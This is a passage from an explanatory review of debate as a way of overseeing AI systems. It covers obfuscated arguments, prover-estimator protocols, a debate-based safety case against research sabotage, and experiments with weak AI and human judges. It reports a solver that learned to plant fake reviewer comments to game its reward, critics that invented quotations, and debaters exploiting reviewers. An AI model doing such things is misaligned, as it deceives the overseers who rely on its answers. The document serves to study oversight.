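Another reader asked what happens if the prover can locate the flaw and the estimator can't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two models with the same heuristics, and that the prover shouldn't be able to hide anything from an estimator that shares its heuristics and can see its reasoning. This doesn't help with an obfuscated argument, where neither model can locate the flaw.

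One reason for hope, according to Barnes, is that the problem may rarely come up in practice. Her recipe might not work for every false claim, or there might usually be a short and stable argument for anything the debaters know. She suspects that the honest debaters in her experiments could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she thinks exceptions are easy to find, and mentions Christiano's example of learning to translate without any translated examples. A model trained on a huge amount of text in an unknown language may be able to translate a sentence correctly, although the evidence for the translation is spread thinly over all of that text.

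She also hopes for a protocol that can determine whether the debaters would have found a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly judge whether a proposed lemma about a primality test is right, but none that let them do the same for a claim that a range of enormous numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048. If a protocol could distinguish these cases, the reviewer could trust a long, fragile argument about the primality test and reject one about the factor.

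Nobody knows how often this problem arises with AI systems. Irving thinks most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect it. Barnes wants experiments to use well-trained reviewers who engage deeply with each debate, and to test whether they nearly always reach the right answer rather than whether debate makes them slightly more accurate. Pfau suggested testing whether stable arguments exist by having AI systems debate whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the reviewer wouldn't. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which approach is more natural, and it is hard to say what would count as independent evidence for that.

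In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou of Harvard report what they describe as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate. They used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents on long-text reasoning tasks with verifiable answers. They took care to match the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but still report misaligned incentives. The result shows that developers can't simply take the rewards from the theorem and expect honest debaters, though one experiment can't show whether the fault lies in the protocol or in how Guan and Hou trained the agents.

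### The gap in the safety case

Some proposals for making AI safe already depend on solving this problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Irving, Pfau and two colleagues at AISI, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The company would use debate to train the agent to answer honestly. One of the sketch's key assumptions is that there are no obfuscated arguments.

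The sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure in which people judge every possible line of argument and counterargument. That procedure would expose an obfuscated argument because somebody would eventually reach the faulty step. A real debate follows only one path, so it might miss that step and accept the argument. The sketch treats this as the main way a debate could reach a different verdict from the full procedure, and it relies on prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished, to prevent it.

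The company would then also have to show that small errors don't change the verdict of the full procedure. The sketch leaves the evidence for this blank because it was unclear how to support the claim. It notes that a failure of stability needn't be dangerous, since the protocol returns no answer when an argument is too fragile. But a company that got no answer to most of its questions would be under pressure to use a less careful method.

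Replacing the challenger with an estimator also brings back a problem that cross-examination had solved. A prover could define a word differently in two subclaims, so that each looks true although the argument is invalid. People who judge only the final statements may never notice. The sketch concludes that its argument isn't strong with current techniques.

### Open questions

The Alignment Project, a research programme run by AISI, has turned many of these gaps into specific questions. The first one in this list from AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* would deal with the changing definitions:

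- Can a protocol bring back counterarguments and cross-examination and still avoid obfuscated arguments? The estimator can give the subclaim about the train's brakes a low probability, but it has no chance to tell the reviewer about wet rails.
- Can an honest prover win if it is worse at estimating probabilities? At present it needs accurate estimates to know which subclaim to choose.
- Can a practical algorithm find the estimator? AISI suspects that the slow procedure in the existence proof is unavoidable without further assumptions, and asks for either a proof or a counterexample.
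- What should a protocol do about the few steps on which everything else depends? Before weighing evidence, for example, an AI system has to interpret the question, and a wrong interpretation would ruin the rest. AISI expects accidental mistakes of this kind to do less harm than deliberate ones, and wants a theorem that makes use of the difference.
- Could a protocol guarantee honesty instead of correctness? An AI system could then give its best guess when no argument is strong enough to establish the answer.

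AISI also asks how to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. Several test reports may seem to support one another even though they all depend on the same faulty instrument. In their 2025 summary, Brown-Cohen and Irving relied on independent evidence to make arguments stable, supporting each fragile step with several pieces of evidence and going with the majority.

Adding evidence to each step looks less promising under the corrected definition of stability. Suppose each of the 100 steps has 11 pieces of evidence, all of them sound. A dishonest estimator can claim that six of the 11 pieces are wrong for one step, without saying which step or which six. That is enough to reject the conclusion, but it lowers the probability of each piece by only about 0.5%, so ρ rises from 100 to about 183. Extra evidence can still protect an argument against unrelated mistakes, but it doesn't stop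 an opponent from spreading a small amount of doubt across many steps.

### Objecting that an outline is too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October by Brown-Cohen and the three researchers who had corrected the theorem, made the clearest progress in 2026. In its protocol, the first debater splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second can object that the outline is too sensitive to small errors. If a calculation confirms that ρ is above an agreed limit, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise, the second debater chooses a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person can judge what is left.

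The random choice works because a false claim with a stable outline must have many false subclaims. Suppose the first debater says that 80 of the 120 studies favour the drug, when at most 60 do. At least 20 of the 80 must then be misreported, so picking one of the 80 at random finds a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time. For other ways of combining subclaims, the second debater can calculate how often to choose each one so that the chance of finding a false one is at least 1/ρ. It has to understand how the argument fits together, but it doesn't need any idea which subclaims are false.

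Three levels of 120 subclaims produce 1,728,000 final statements. If ρ is at most 4 at every level, one debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/4³, or 1/64, and 191 debates expose it about 95% of the time. The second debater has to be honest and follow the rules, but unlike the estimator, it doesn't have to adapt to the first debater's strategy. The guarantee also holds for every individual question, not just on average over many.

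The 100-step argument still fails. If the limit on ρ is 4, the first debater loses as soon as it presents the argument, even if every step is true. If the limit is 100, the second debater has a 1% chance of choosing the false step. It then takes 299 debates to have a 95% chance of exposing that step, and reading all 100 steps would be less work.

No protocol can do much better if the only way to learn about a step is to ask for a human judgement. The lower bound for 1,000 separate statements also applies here, so a challenger and reviewer who want to be right 90% of the time need at least 80 judgements between them. This answers the question of whether stability is necessary, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues had left open. Chen and colleagues found much the same limit with a single AI system, which is why most of their protocols require robust computations. The exception instead assumes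 that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and it is hard to imagine that human judgement is one.

The lower bound does not rule out Barnes's second hope, because it assumes that each judgement is unpredictable until somebody asks for it. A mathematician who examines a lemma uses concepts that apply to many lemmas at once. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* ends by asking a similar question, whether a protocol could make use of the fact that the second debater can solve the same problems as the first, and nobody has yet found a protocol that does.

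Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues suggest that, for now, people might divide claims into two kinds. Mathematical claims often depend on every step, so the debaters could have to prove them in Lean. Scientific claims often rest on many imperfect pieces of evidence, which the debaters could argue about. But some important claims fit neither description. For example, the shopping app is safe only if all 1,000 statements about it are true, and no proof assistant can decide what its customers would regard as private.

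## Do reviewers judge more accurately when they see a debate?

Reviewers who see a debate usually judge more accurately than reviewers who question a single AI system that has to defend an assigned answer. They don't reliably do better than reviewers who get no help, unless the debaters can tell them something they didn't know. In most of the experiments, weaker AI models stood in for human reviewers.

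In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weaker models, acting as reviewers, to decide whether a stronger model's answers were right. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, in which the solver uses a few pairs of grids to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then applies it to a new grid. Software could check every answer, so the researchers knew when a reviewer was wrong. The reviewers saw the whole problem and the whole answer.

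In the debates, one copy of the stronger model solved the problem and argued for its solution, while another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. In the baseline, the first copy argued for its solution without a critic.

The researchers scored reviewers by macro-F1. If a reviewer makes m mistakes and correctly identifies c of the right answers, its score for right answers is 2c/(2c + m). The score for wrong answers works the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Macro-F1 penalises reviewers that approve everything. If 70 of 100 answers are right, such a reviewer is correct 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 41%.

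| Task | Stronger model | Reviewer | Change in score with a debate | Reviewer did its own checking (baseline → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
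| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers only correct verdicts. The two small changes at the bottom could easily be due to chance. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B depended partly on the reviewer's instructions, and simpler instructions reduced it to 7.3 points.

Where debate helped, reviewers approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. The critic often raised something the reviewer could check, such as an input that makes the program fail. A reviewer may be able to check this even if it could never have solved the problem. Gemini 3 Flash benefited from debate even though it solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

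Elasky and his co-authors think debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided reviewer at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the reviewer must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The two unsuccessful pairs met neither condition, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs.

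Letting the two sides reply to each other had no measurable benefit. Reviewers in the successful pairs gave the same verdict with or without these replies at least 94% of the time. A second solver arguing for its own answer did not help as much as a critic, at least on the programming problems. So a developer who wants a verdict on some code could get most of the benefit from one independent critique.

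But the critic in this experiment was free to agree with the solution and had nothing to gain by lying. In the successful pairs, the reviewers' scores were within 3 points of the critic's, so the reviewers had in effect adopted its judgement. That works well when the critic is honest, but debate is supposed to work even when the reviewer can't trust either side.

### Missing information and missing ability

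Most earlier experiments hid a text from the reviewer. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate between people didn't significantly help reviewers answer questions about a text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters and a hidden text, and their reviewers did better with debate than with consultancy. The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

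AI debaters were soon good enough to help reviewers judge more accurately. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), reviewers chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they couldn't read. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and software marked the quotations that appeared in the text.

| Reviewer | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
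|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who can read the stories get about 89% of such questions right, so a debate was almost as good as reading the text. Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model found most convincing. AI reviewers became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an experiment in which models learned to debate, again about hidden stories, by competing against themselves. According to Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only method in that experiment where reviewers became significantly more accurate as the AI systems got stronger.

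When a reviewer can't see the story she is asked about, a debater can give her the information she lacks. If the question is who sabotaged the ship, the debater can quote the sentence in which the engineer cuts a cable, and she needs no special skill to understand it. A reviewer who can't follow a proof already has every line in front of her but lacks the ability to judge it, and a quotation won't give her that ability. The debate helps only if it leads her to a smaller question that she can answer, such as whether a minus sign on page 212 should be a plus.

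Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets, with AI models of different strengths as reviewers. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. When the researchers hid a text from the reviewers, debate also beat reviewers answering alone, though not reviewers who could read the text. On the other tasks, which included mathematics, coding and logic, the reviewer could see everything the debaters saw, and debate had little or no advantage over a weaker reviewer answering alone. A research note from November 2026 also found little or no benefit over a lone reviewer when the task was to review research.

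These results may understate what debate can do. Kenton and colleagues suspect that AI reviewers are poor at judging debates because they are trained mostly to answer questions directly. Still, the results suggest that the large gains when reviewers couldn't see the story came mainly from the quotations. The 2026 results on code and logic are better evidence that debate can help a reviewer who lacks ability, since those reviewers had all the information from the start.

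### A baseline that is easy to beat

In most of these studies, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a reviewer who always believed the consultant would be right half the time. Michael says in his talk that the AI reviewer in one earlier study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a reviewer can be right at most 60% of the time. Beating that baseline may show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side chosen at random.

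Letting the consultant choose its answer creates the opposite problem. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics questions. A reviewer who always believed it would therefore be very accurate, but would also believe it when it lied.

They propose measuring how much an AI system gains by telling the truth. Let p be the probability that the reviewer gives the true answer after an AI system has argued for it, and r the probability that she gives the false answer after the system has argued for that instead. The measure is

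log p − log r.

If p is 0.8 and r is 0.6, this is about 0.29. At zero, the system does equally well by lying.

Their experiment used 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the reviewer and stronger models, some of them with calculators, as the debaters. They scored it with a version of the measure that runs from −2 to 2:

| Method | Advantage of telling the truth |
|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |
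| No help | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The scores for debate and no help correspond to reviewers who give the right answer an average probability of about 85% and 81% respectively, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Consultancy did far worse than no help. It also did far worse than a single argument, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the conversation itself made this reviewer easier to manipulate. They tested only one reviewer model on easy questions, and stronger reviewers might benefit more from asking questions. But comparing debate only with consultancy can make debate look much more useful than it is.

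### People who already have an opinion

Two recent studies asked human reviewers for their own answer before showing them a debate, so we can see whether the debate improved on it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Half accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical. The AI systems could cite reference sources, so they could supply information as well as arguments.

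In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people's judgments on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

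| Topic | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known science | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known science | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gain in the second study is larger but harder to interpret. The debate group started 10 points behind the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Even after the debate, its members did only moderately better than chance. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

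In the COVID-19 study, consultants corrected many mistakes but also caused many. When a consultant argued against someone's first answer, 75% of people with a wrong answer switched to the right one, and 51% of people with a right answer abandoned it. Among people who accepted the scientific consensus, 23% of consultancy sessions turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 9% of debates. Sceptics also did slightly better with debate than with consultancy, but that difference could be due to chance.

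A reviewer could use only the verdicts she feels sure about. Carro and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. After a debate, 75% of the verdicts rated at least 85 were right, compared with 61% of all verdicts. But only about 28% of verdicts were rated that high, and a 25% error rate is far too high for a claim about a train's brakes.

Combining several people's verdicts worked better. Majority votes in small groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

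AI reviewers in the same study had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it supplies information the reviewer lacks, and less when it has to change a belief she already holds. The AI models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so the debaters had little new information to give them.

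People were better reviewers than AI models in the study with hidden stories. But in the COVID-19 study, AI models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people, so it would be risky to predict human reviewers' accuracy from experiments with AI reviewers.

### Debaters who learn to win

All the AI debaters described so far, except those in the 2024 self-play study, were existing models instructed to debate. Training models to win debates gives them many chances to learn what fools the reviewer.

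In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Google Gemini model on competition mathematics. A weaker Gemini model acted as the reviewer, and its verdicts were the reward. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reviewer approved more and more of its solutions. The solver had learned to add fake reviewer comments, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The reviewer's written assessments also became less thorough, shrinking from 3,000 words to 500.

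With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, only 2 points higher than without one, and stayed close to that level. A solver trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because on a task with no known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall and wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic didn't become honest. It was told to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for winning, and by late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out steps that the solver had really skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the reviewer favoured. Limiting critiques to 150 words or less fixed this but left little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that critics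 will learn to exploit the reviewer unless developers restrict them.

They then weakened the reviewer by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict. The critic now invented quotations from the solution, and the reviewer often accepted them as real. Letting the solver reply to the critique made the reviewer more reliable, and the solver's accuracy almost matched what it had reached with the stronger reviewer. So replies can help, at least when the critic has learned to invent evidence and the reviewer is too weak to detect it.

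In another experiment, the researchers trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved slowly when its reward depended on convincing the reviewer of the truth. This is a problem for debate even without obfuscated arguments, because an opponent may recognize that a solution is wrong and still fail to convince the reviewer.

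In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each of 28 problems in programming, logic and formal proof in Lean, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They then picked the solutions that did best with the reviewer, much as training would favour them.

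On the programming problems, picking the solutions that the unaided reviewer liked best yielded solutions that were more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic reversed this. Also picking the most effective critiques made no measurable difference, which fits the earlier finding that one ordinary critique brings most of the benefit. Replies to the critique helped with programming and logic but made results worse on the Lean proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

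The group also noticed that reviewers stopped believing a critic that had raised mistaken objections, even when its next objection was correct. To save money, the group had given the critics no space to reason in private, so a critic would often announce several faults, correct itself, and only then find a real one.

### Judging one step at a time

Recursive debate ends with the reviewer judging a single small statement, so people need to judge such statements reliably. In 2020, William Saunders and colleagues tested a related idea called factored evaluation. People judged single steps of an argument in isolation, and the researchers combined their judgements into a verdict on the whole argument. The verdict was unreliable. Even occasional mistakes can cause this, because they add up over many steps.

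Kenton and colleagues tried something similar in their 2026 experiments without a critic. They told the solver to write its solution in short, numbered steps so the reviewer could check them one by one. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the strict format distracted the solver from the mathematics, so the result isn't clear evidence that reviewers can't use small steps.

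A weak reviewer may find cooperation easier to follow than an argument. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests a method in which two AI systems with different answers work through their disagreement step by step and try to agree. The weakest reviewer was 6.3 points more accurate with this method than with debate, while two stronger reviewers were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. The stronger reviewers could probably learn more from seeing the two sides attack each other. Cooperation also protects less against error if both systems share a mistake or would benefit from the same false answer.

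### Harder opponents and harder problems

The theory's guarantees assume debaters trained until neither can improve, but most experiments involve no training. Kenton and colleagues (2026) had earlier and later versions of their debaters compete, and both sides seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training. But the critic still wasn't making good use of its ability to recognise wrong answers, so the debaters had probably settled on strategies that weren't the best possible.

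Human reviewers have mostly judged questions that people can answer easily once they have the right facts. In the recent experiments on hard mathematics and programming, the reviewers were AI models, often closely related to the models they were judging. None of these studies asked people to judge a long argument at the frontier of research, where they would lack both the facts and the ability to follow the reasoning.

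The wrong answers in these experiments were also fairly easy to expose. Most were unintentional mistakes, or short answers that a model had to defend. Kenton and colleagues instructed their solver to give wrong answers, but it did so badly at first and once wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems properly, because right answers were easier to defend. That is encouraging for problems the solver can solve, but on harder ones a convincing false argument may be easier to find than a true one, as the human debaters in Barnes's physics experiments showed.

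Average accuracy doesn't reveal the weak spots that a dishonest debater could exploit, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also measuring how a method performs in its worst cases. Mathematics is now a good subject for such tests because Lean has certified many new results that hardly anyone understands. Researchers could have two AI systems debate whether such a result or its negation is true, ask mathematicians from other fields to judge, and compare their verdicts with Lean's certificate.

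## Does following a debate leave the reviewer understanding why the result is true?

A reviewer may follow a debate without coming to understand why the result is true, and the theory of debate doesn't require that understanding. She can accept a claim because she has grasped the argument for it, or because she thinks a capable opponent would have exposed any flaw. Either reason can lead her to the right verdict, but the second doesn't enable her to say why the claim is true.

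Suppose the update to the shopping app is safe after all. The challenger leads the reviewer through three splits to the statement that the message about a failed payment contains only an error code. She reads the line of code and confirms this. She then accepts the whole update because a challenger trying to win found nothing better to attack, though she has understood only one statement out of 1,000.

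If an engineer later told the reviewer that the challenger had malfunctioned and picked its subclaims at random, she would have little reason left to believe the update is safe. But a reader who understands the picture of dots wouldn't care whether anyone had tried to refute it. Most real reviewers probably rely partly on understanding the argument and partly on trusting the challenger, and may not know how much they rely on each.

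The theorems about debate require the reviewer only to trust the contest. They guarantee that she rarely accepts a false claim (soundness) and that she usually accepts a true claim if a debater defends it honestly (completeness). Neither guarantee requires her to know anything at the end beyond her verdict. In the debate about a circuit of a million logic gates, she reads 23 bits, fewer than the 24 a computer normally uses to store three letters of English, so there is no room for an explanation.

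### Almost certain, and none the wiser

Cryptographers have designed protocols that convince a reviewer and deliberately teach her nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced these zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. The usual illustration involves two balls, one red and one green, and a reviewer who is colour-blind. The balls look identical to her. An AI system with a camera claims that they have different colours, and she tests it as follows:

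1. She holds one ball in each hand and shows them to the camera.
2. She puts her hands behind her back and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she swaps the balls.
3. She shows them again and asks whether she swapped them.

If the balls have different colours, the AI can answer correctly every time. If they are identical, it can only guess, with a 1/2 chance of being right each time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so after 20 right answers she is almost certain that the AI can tell the balls apart. She still doesn't know which one is red. She doesn't even know that the AI is going by colour, because one ball might have a scratch that she can't feel.

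She learns so little because she already knew whether she had swapped the balls, so she could have written out the whole conversation herself. Cryptographers turned this observation into a definition. Roughly, a protocol is zero-knowledge if the reviewer could have produced a record just like the real one without the other party's help. So a recording of the test wouldn't convince her friends, because she and the AI might have agreed on the swaps beforehand.

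The same can be done for theorems. In 1986 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson described a zero-knowledge proof that somebody has coloured a map with three colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Many maps cannot be coloured this way. The prover hides each country's colour under a cup, and the reviewer picks a border and lifts the two cups beside it. The prover then swaps the colours at random, for example turning red countries blue and blue ones red, and covers the map again. If the map has 100 borders and the colouring is faulty, each round has at least a 1% chance of exposing the fault, so 299 rounds expose it about 95% of the time. If the colouring is valid, the reviewer sees only two different colours, chosen at random, in each round.

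Computer scientists can turn the statement "this theorem has a formal proof of at most a million lines" into the question of whether a particular map can be coloured in this way. Anyone with the proof can work out the colouring. On a computer, encryption replaces the cups, so the method depends on the encryption being hard to break. In principle, Alpöge could have convinced other mathematicians that the Riemann hypothesis has a formal proof without releasing a line of it, though the map would have been enormous. They would then not even have had his code to search for ideas.

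A zero-knowledge proof can make a reviewer almost certain that a result is true without adding to her understanding of why. So although a debate isn't designed to hide anything, her confidence after one doesn't measure how much she has understood.

### What an outline can teach

In an ordinary debate, the reviewer reads the outline, which is the top level of the argument's plan, and sees where the challenger attacks and how the proposer answers. On Hamami and Morris's account, knowing the top level of a proof's plan is part of understanding the proof.

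In the argument that the train will always stop in time, the challenger disputes the subclaim about the brakes and produces measurements showing that on wet rails the brakes slow the train by only 0.8 metres per second every second. At that rate the train would hit the obstacle, so the reviewer rejects the argument.

The reviewer has learned more than the verdict, because the outline includes the calculation of the stopping distance and she can try other numbers in it. If the train slows to 25 metres per second whenever it rains, it travels 5 metres before the brakes come on and about 391 metres afterwards, so it stops with more than 100 of the sensor's 500 metres to spare. Neither debater suggested this case. Avigad associates understanding with several abilities, including adapting an argument to a new case, which the reviewer can do here after a single debate.

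The challenger's choice to dispute the brakes, rather than the sensor or the software, is also informative. If the reviewer judges ten debates about different trains and the challengers keep asking about wet rails, she will probably start asking about them herself. She might learn more by choosing some of the disputed points, because she would have to work out what the conclusion depends on. In the experiments with invented robots, people discovered more when they produced explanations themselves, although nobody seems to have tested this with debates.

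A debate is probably better at teaching people why a false claim is false than why a true claim is true. When the reviewer of the shopping app sees a line of code that adds a customer's email address to a crash report, she knows what is wrong with the update. A safe update has no comparable line, because its safety depends on all 1,000 statements. Confirming one of them doesn't show her what keeps the rest of the data private.

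### Two outlines of one theorem

How much the reviewer learns also depends on how the proposer splits the claim. For example, p² − 1 is a multiple of 24 for every prime p greater than 3. One proof outline has eight subclaims, one for each remainder p can leave when divided by 24. If the challenger picks the remainder 7, the reviewer calculates that 7² − 1 is 48, which is twice 24, and confirms the subclaim. Her verdict is right, but she still doesn't know why the theorem holds.

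Another outline has two subclaims, that n² − 1 is a multiple of 3 and that it is a multiple of 8. Suppose the challenger picks the first. The proposer answers with the argument about the three consecutive numbers n − 1, n and n + 1. The reviewer now understands why n² − 1 is a multiple of 3, and may notice that n doesn't have to be prime. But the debate followed only one path, so she has heard nothing about why it is a multiple of 8. She would have to work that out for herself or ask after the debate.

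Both outlines are correct and lead to the same verdict. The rules don't favour the one that explains more, and training might well favour the other, because each of its eight subclaims needs only one short calculation that the reviewer is unlikely to get wrong. In the debate about the number of primes below a million, the proposer splits the range at points that are convenient for locating an error but have nothing to do with prime numbers. A reviewer who followed all 20 halvings would know no more than before about why there are 78,498 primes.

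The best-developed remedies for obfuscated arguments may make this worse. They favour stable arguments, such as that a drug works because 80 of 120 studies found that it does. A reviewer can accept this argument without knowing what the drug does in the body. An explanation of why the drug works would more likely be a chain: the drug blocks an enzyme, the enzyme produces a substance, and the substance causes the inflammation. If any link is wrong, the whole explanation fails, so a protocol that requires stability would tend to reject it, even if it is true. The debaters could use the studies to show that the drug works and present the chain separately as an explanation, but then the protocol would give the reviewer no assurance that the explanation is correct.

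### Feeling that one understands

A reviewer who has learned little from a debate may not realise it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises their method. Participants rated on a 7-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. In several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the mechanisms than they had before.

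Rozenblit and Keil also found that people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, films or procedures such as cooking pasta. The reviewer can probably judge fairly well whether she remembers who said what in a debate, since that is like remembering the plot of a film. Her sense of why the claim is true is closer to her sense of how a zipper works, so she should trust it less.

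Reviewers seem likely to make two related mistakes after a debate. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that people who understand what they can observe often assume they also understand the underlying mechanism. A reviewer who understands an outline could likewise assume that she understands the hundreds of pages that support it. People may also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses people who mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how it works. Similarly, a reviewer who can describe how the proposer won may believe she can explain the theorem.

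Being able to ask the debaters more questions could add to the problem. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and predicts that such illusions will grow as answers become easier to get. A reviewer could plausibly feel that she understands the wet rails because she could always ask about them.

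### Explanations that are convincing and wrong

The feeling of understanding can do harm, partly because incorrect explanations can produce it too. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) recruited 80 people online and divided them into five groups of 16. Each person judged whether 20 claims were true, and half of them were. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and tried to make them hard to judge. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT of why the claim was true or false. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims.

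| What people saw | Accuracy on all claims | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Overall, the explanations helped as much as the passages, and people needed only about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who had no help. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, so they apparently didn't notice the difference. Many said afterwards that the explanations looked convincing, especially those that quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

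The 35% comes from only about 70 judgements, and ChatGPT has improved a lot since 2023. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, so people may not do any better now when the explanation is wrong.

A fourth group saw ChatGPT argue for both sides, which amounts to a debate with one round and no replies. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. When told to argue that this was false, ChatGPT cited proposals for future missions as evidence that more than one spacecraft had already been there. It also said that Neptune has 14 known moons, and presented this as contradicting "more than 13". A reader can see that this second argument is bad without knowing any astronomy.

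Seeing both sides made people less likely to follow ChatGPT when it was wrong, but they weren't significantly more accurate than people who read only the Wikipedia passages. Si and colleagues also showed people the passages and the explanation together, which had no clear advantage over the passages alone. The study measured whether people reached the right answer, so we don't know how many could have explained it.

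### Persuaded by the amount of information

AI systems have become far better at changing people's minds since then. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win bonuses of £1,000. In another experiment, an AI system was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

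The advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts matched an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. In a debate both sides can write quickly, so neither gains an unfair advantage, but the reviewer still has to keep up with them. Limits on length might therefore help her understand as well as protect her verdict, though a strict limit could leave no room for the explanation.

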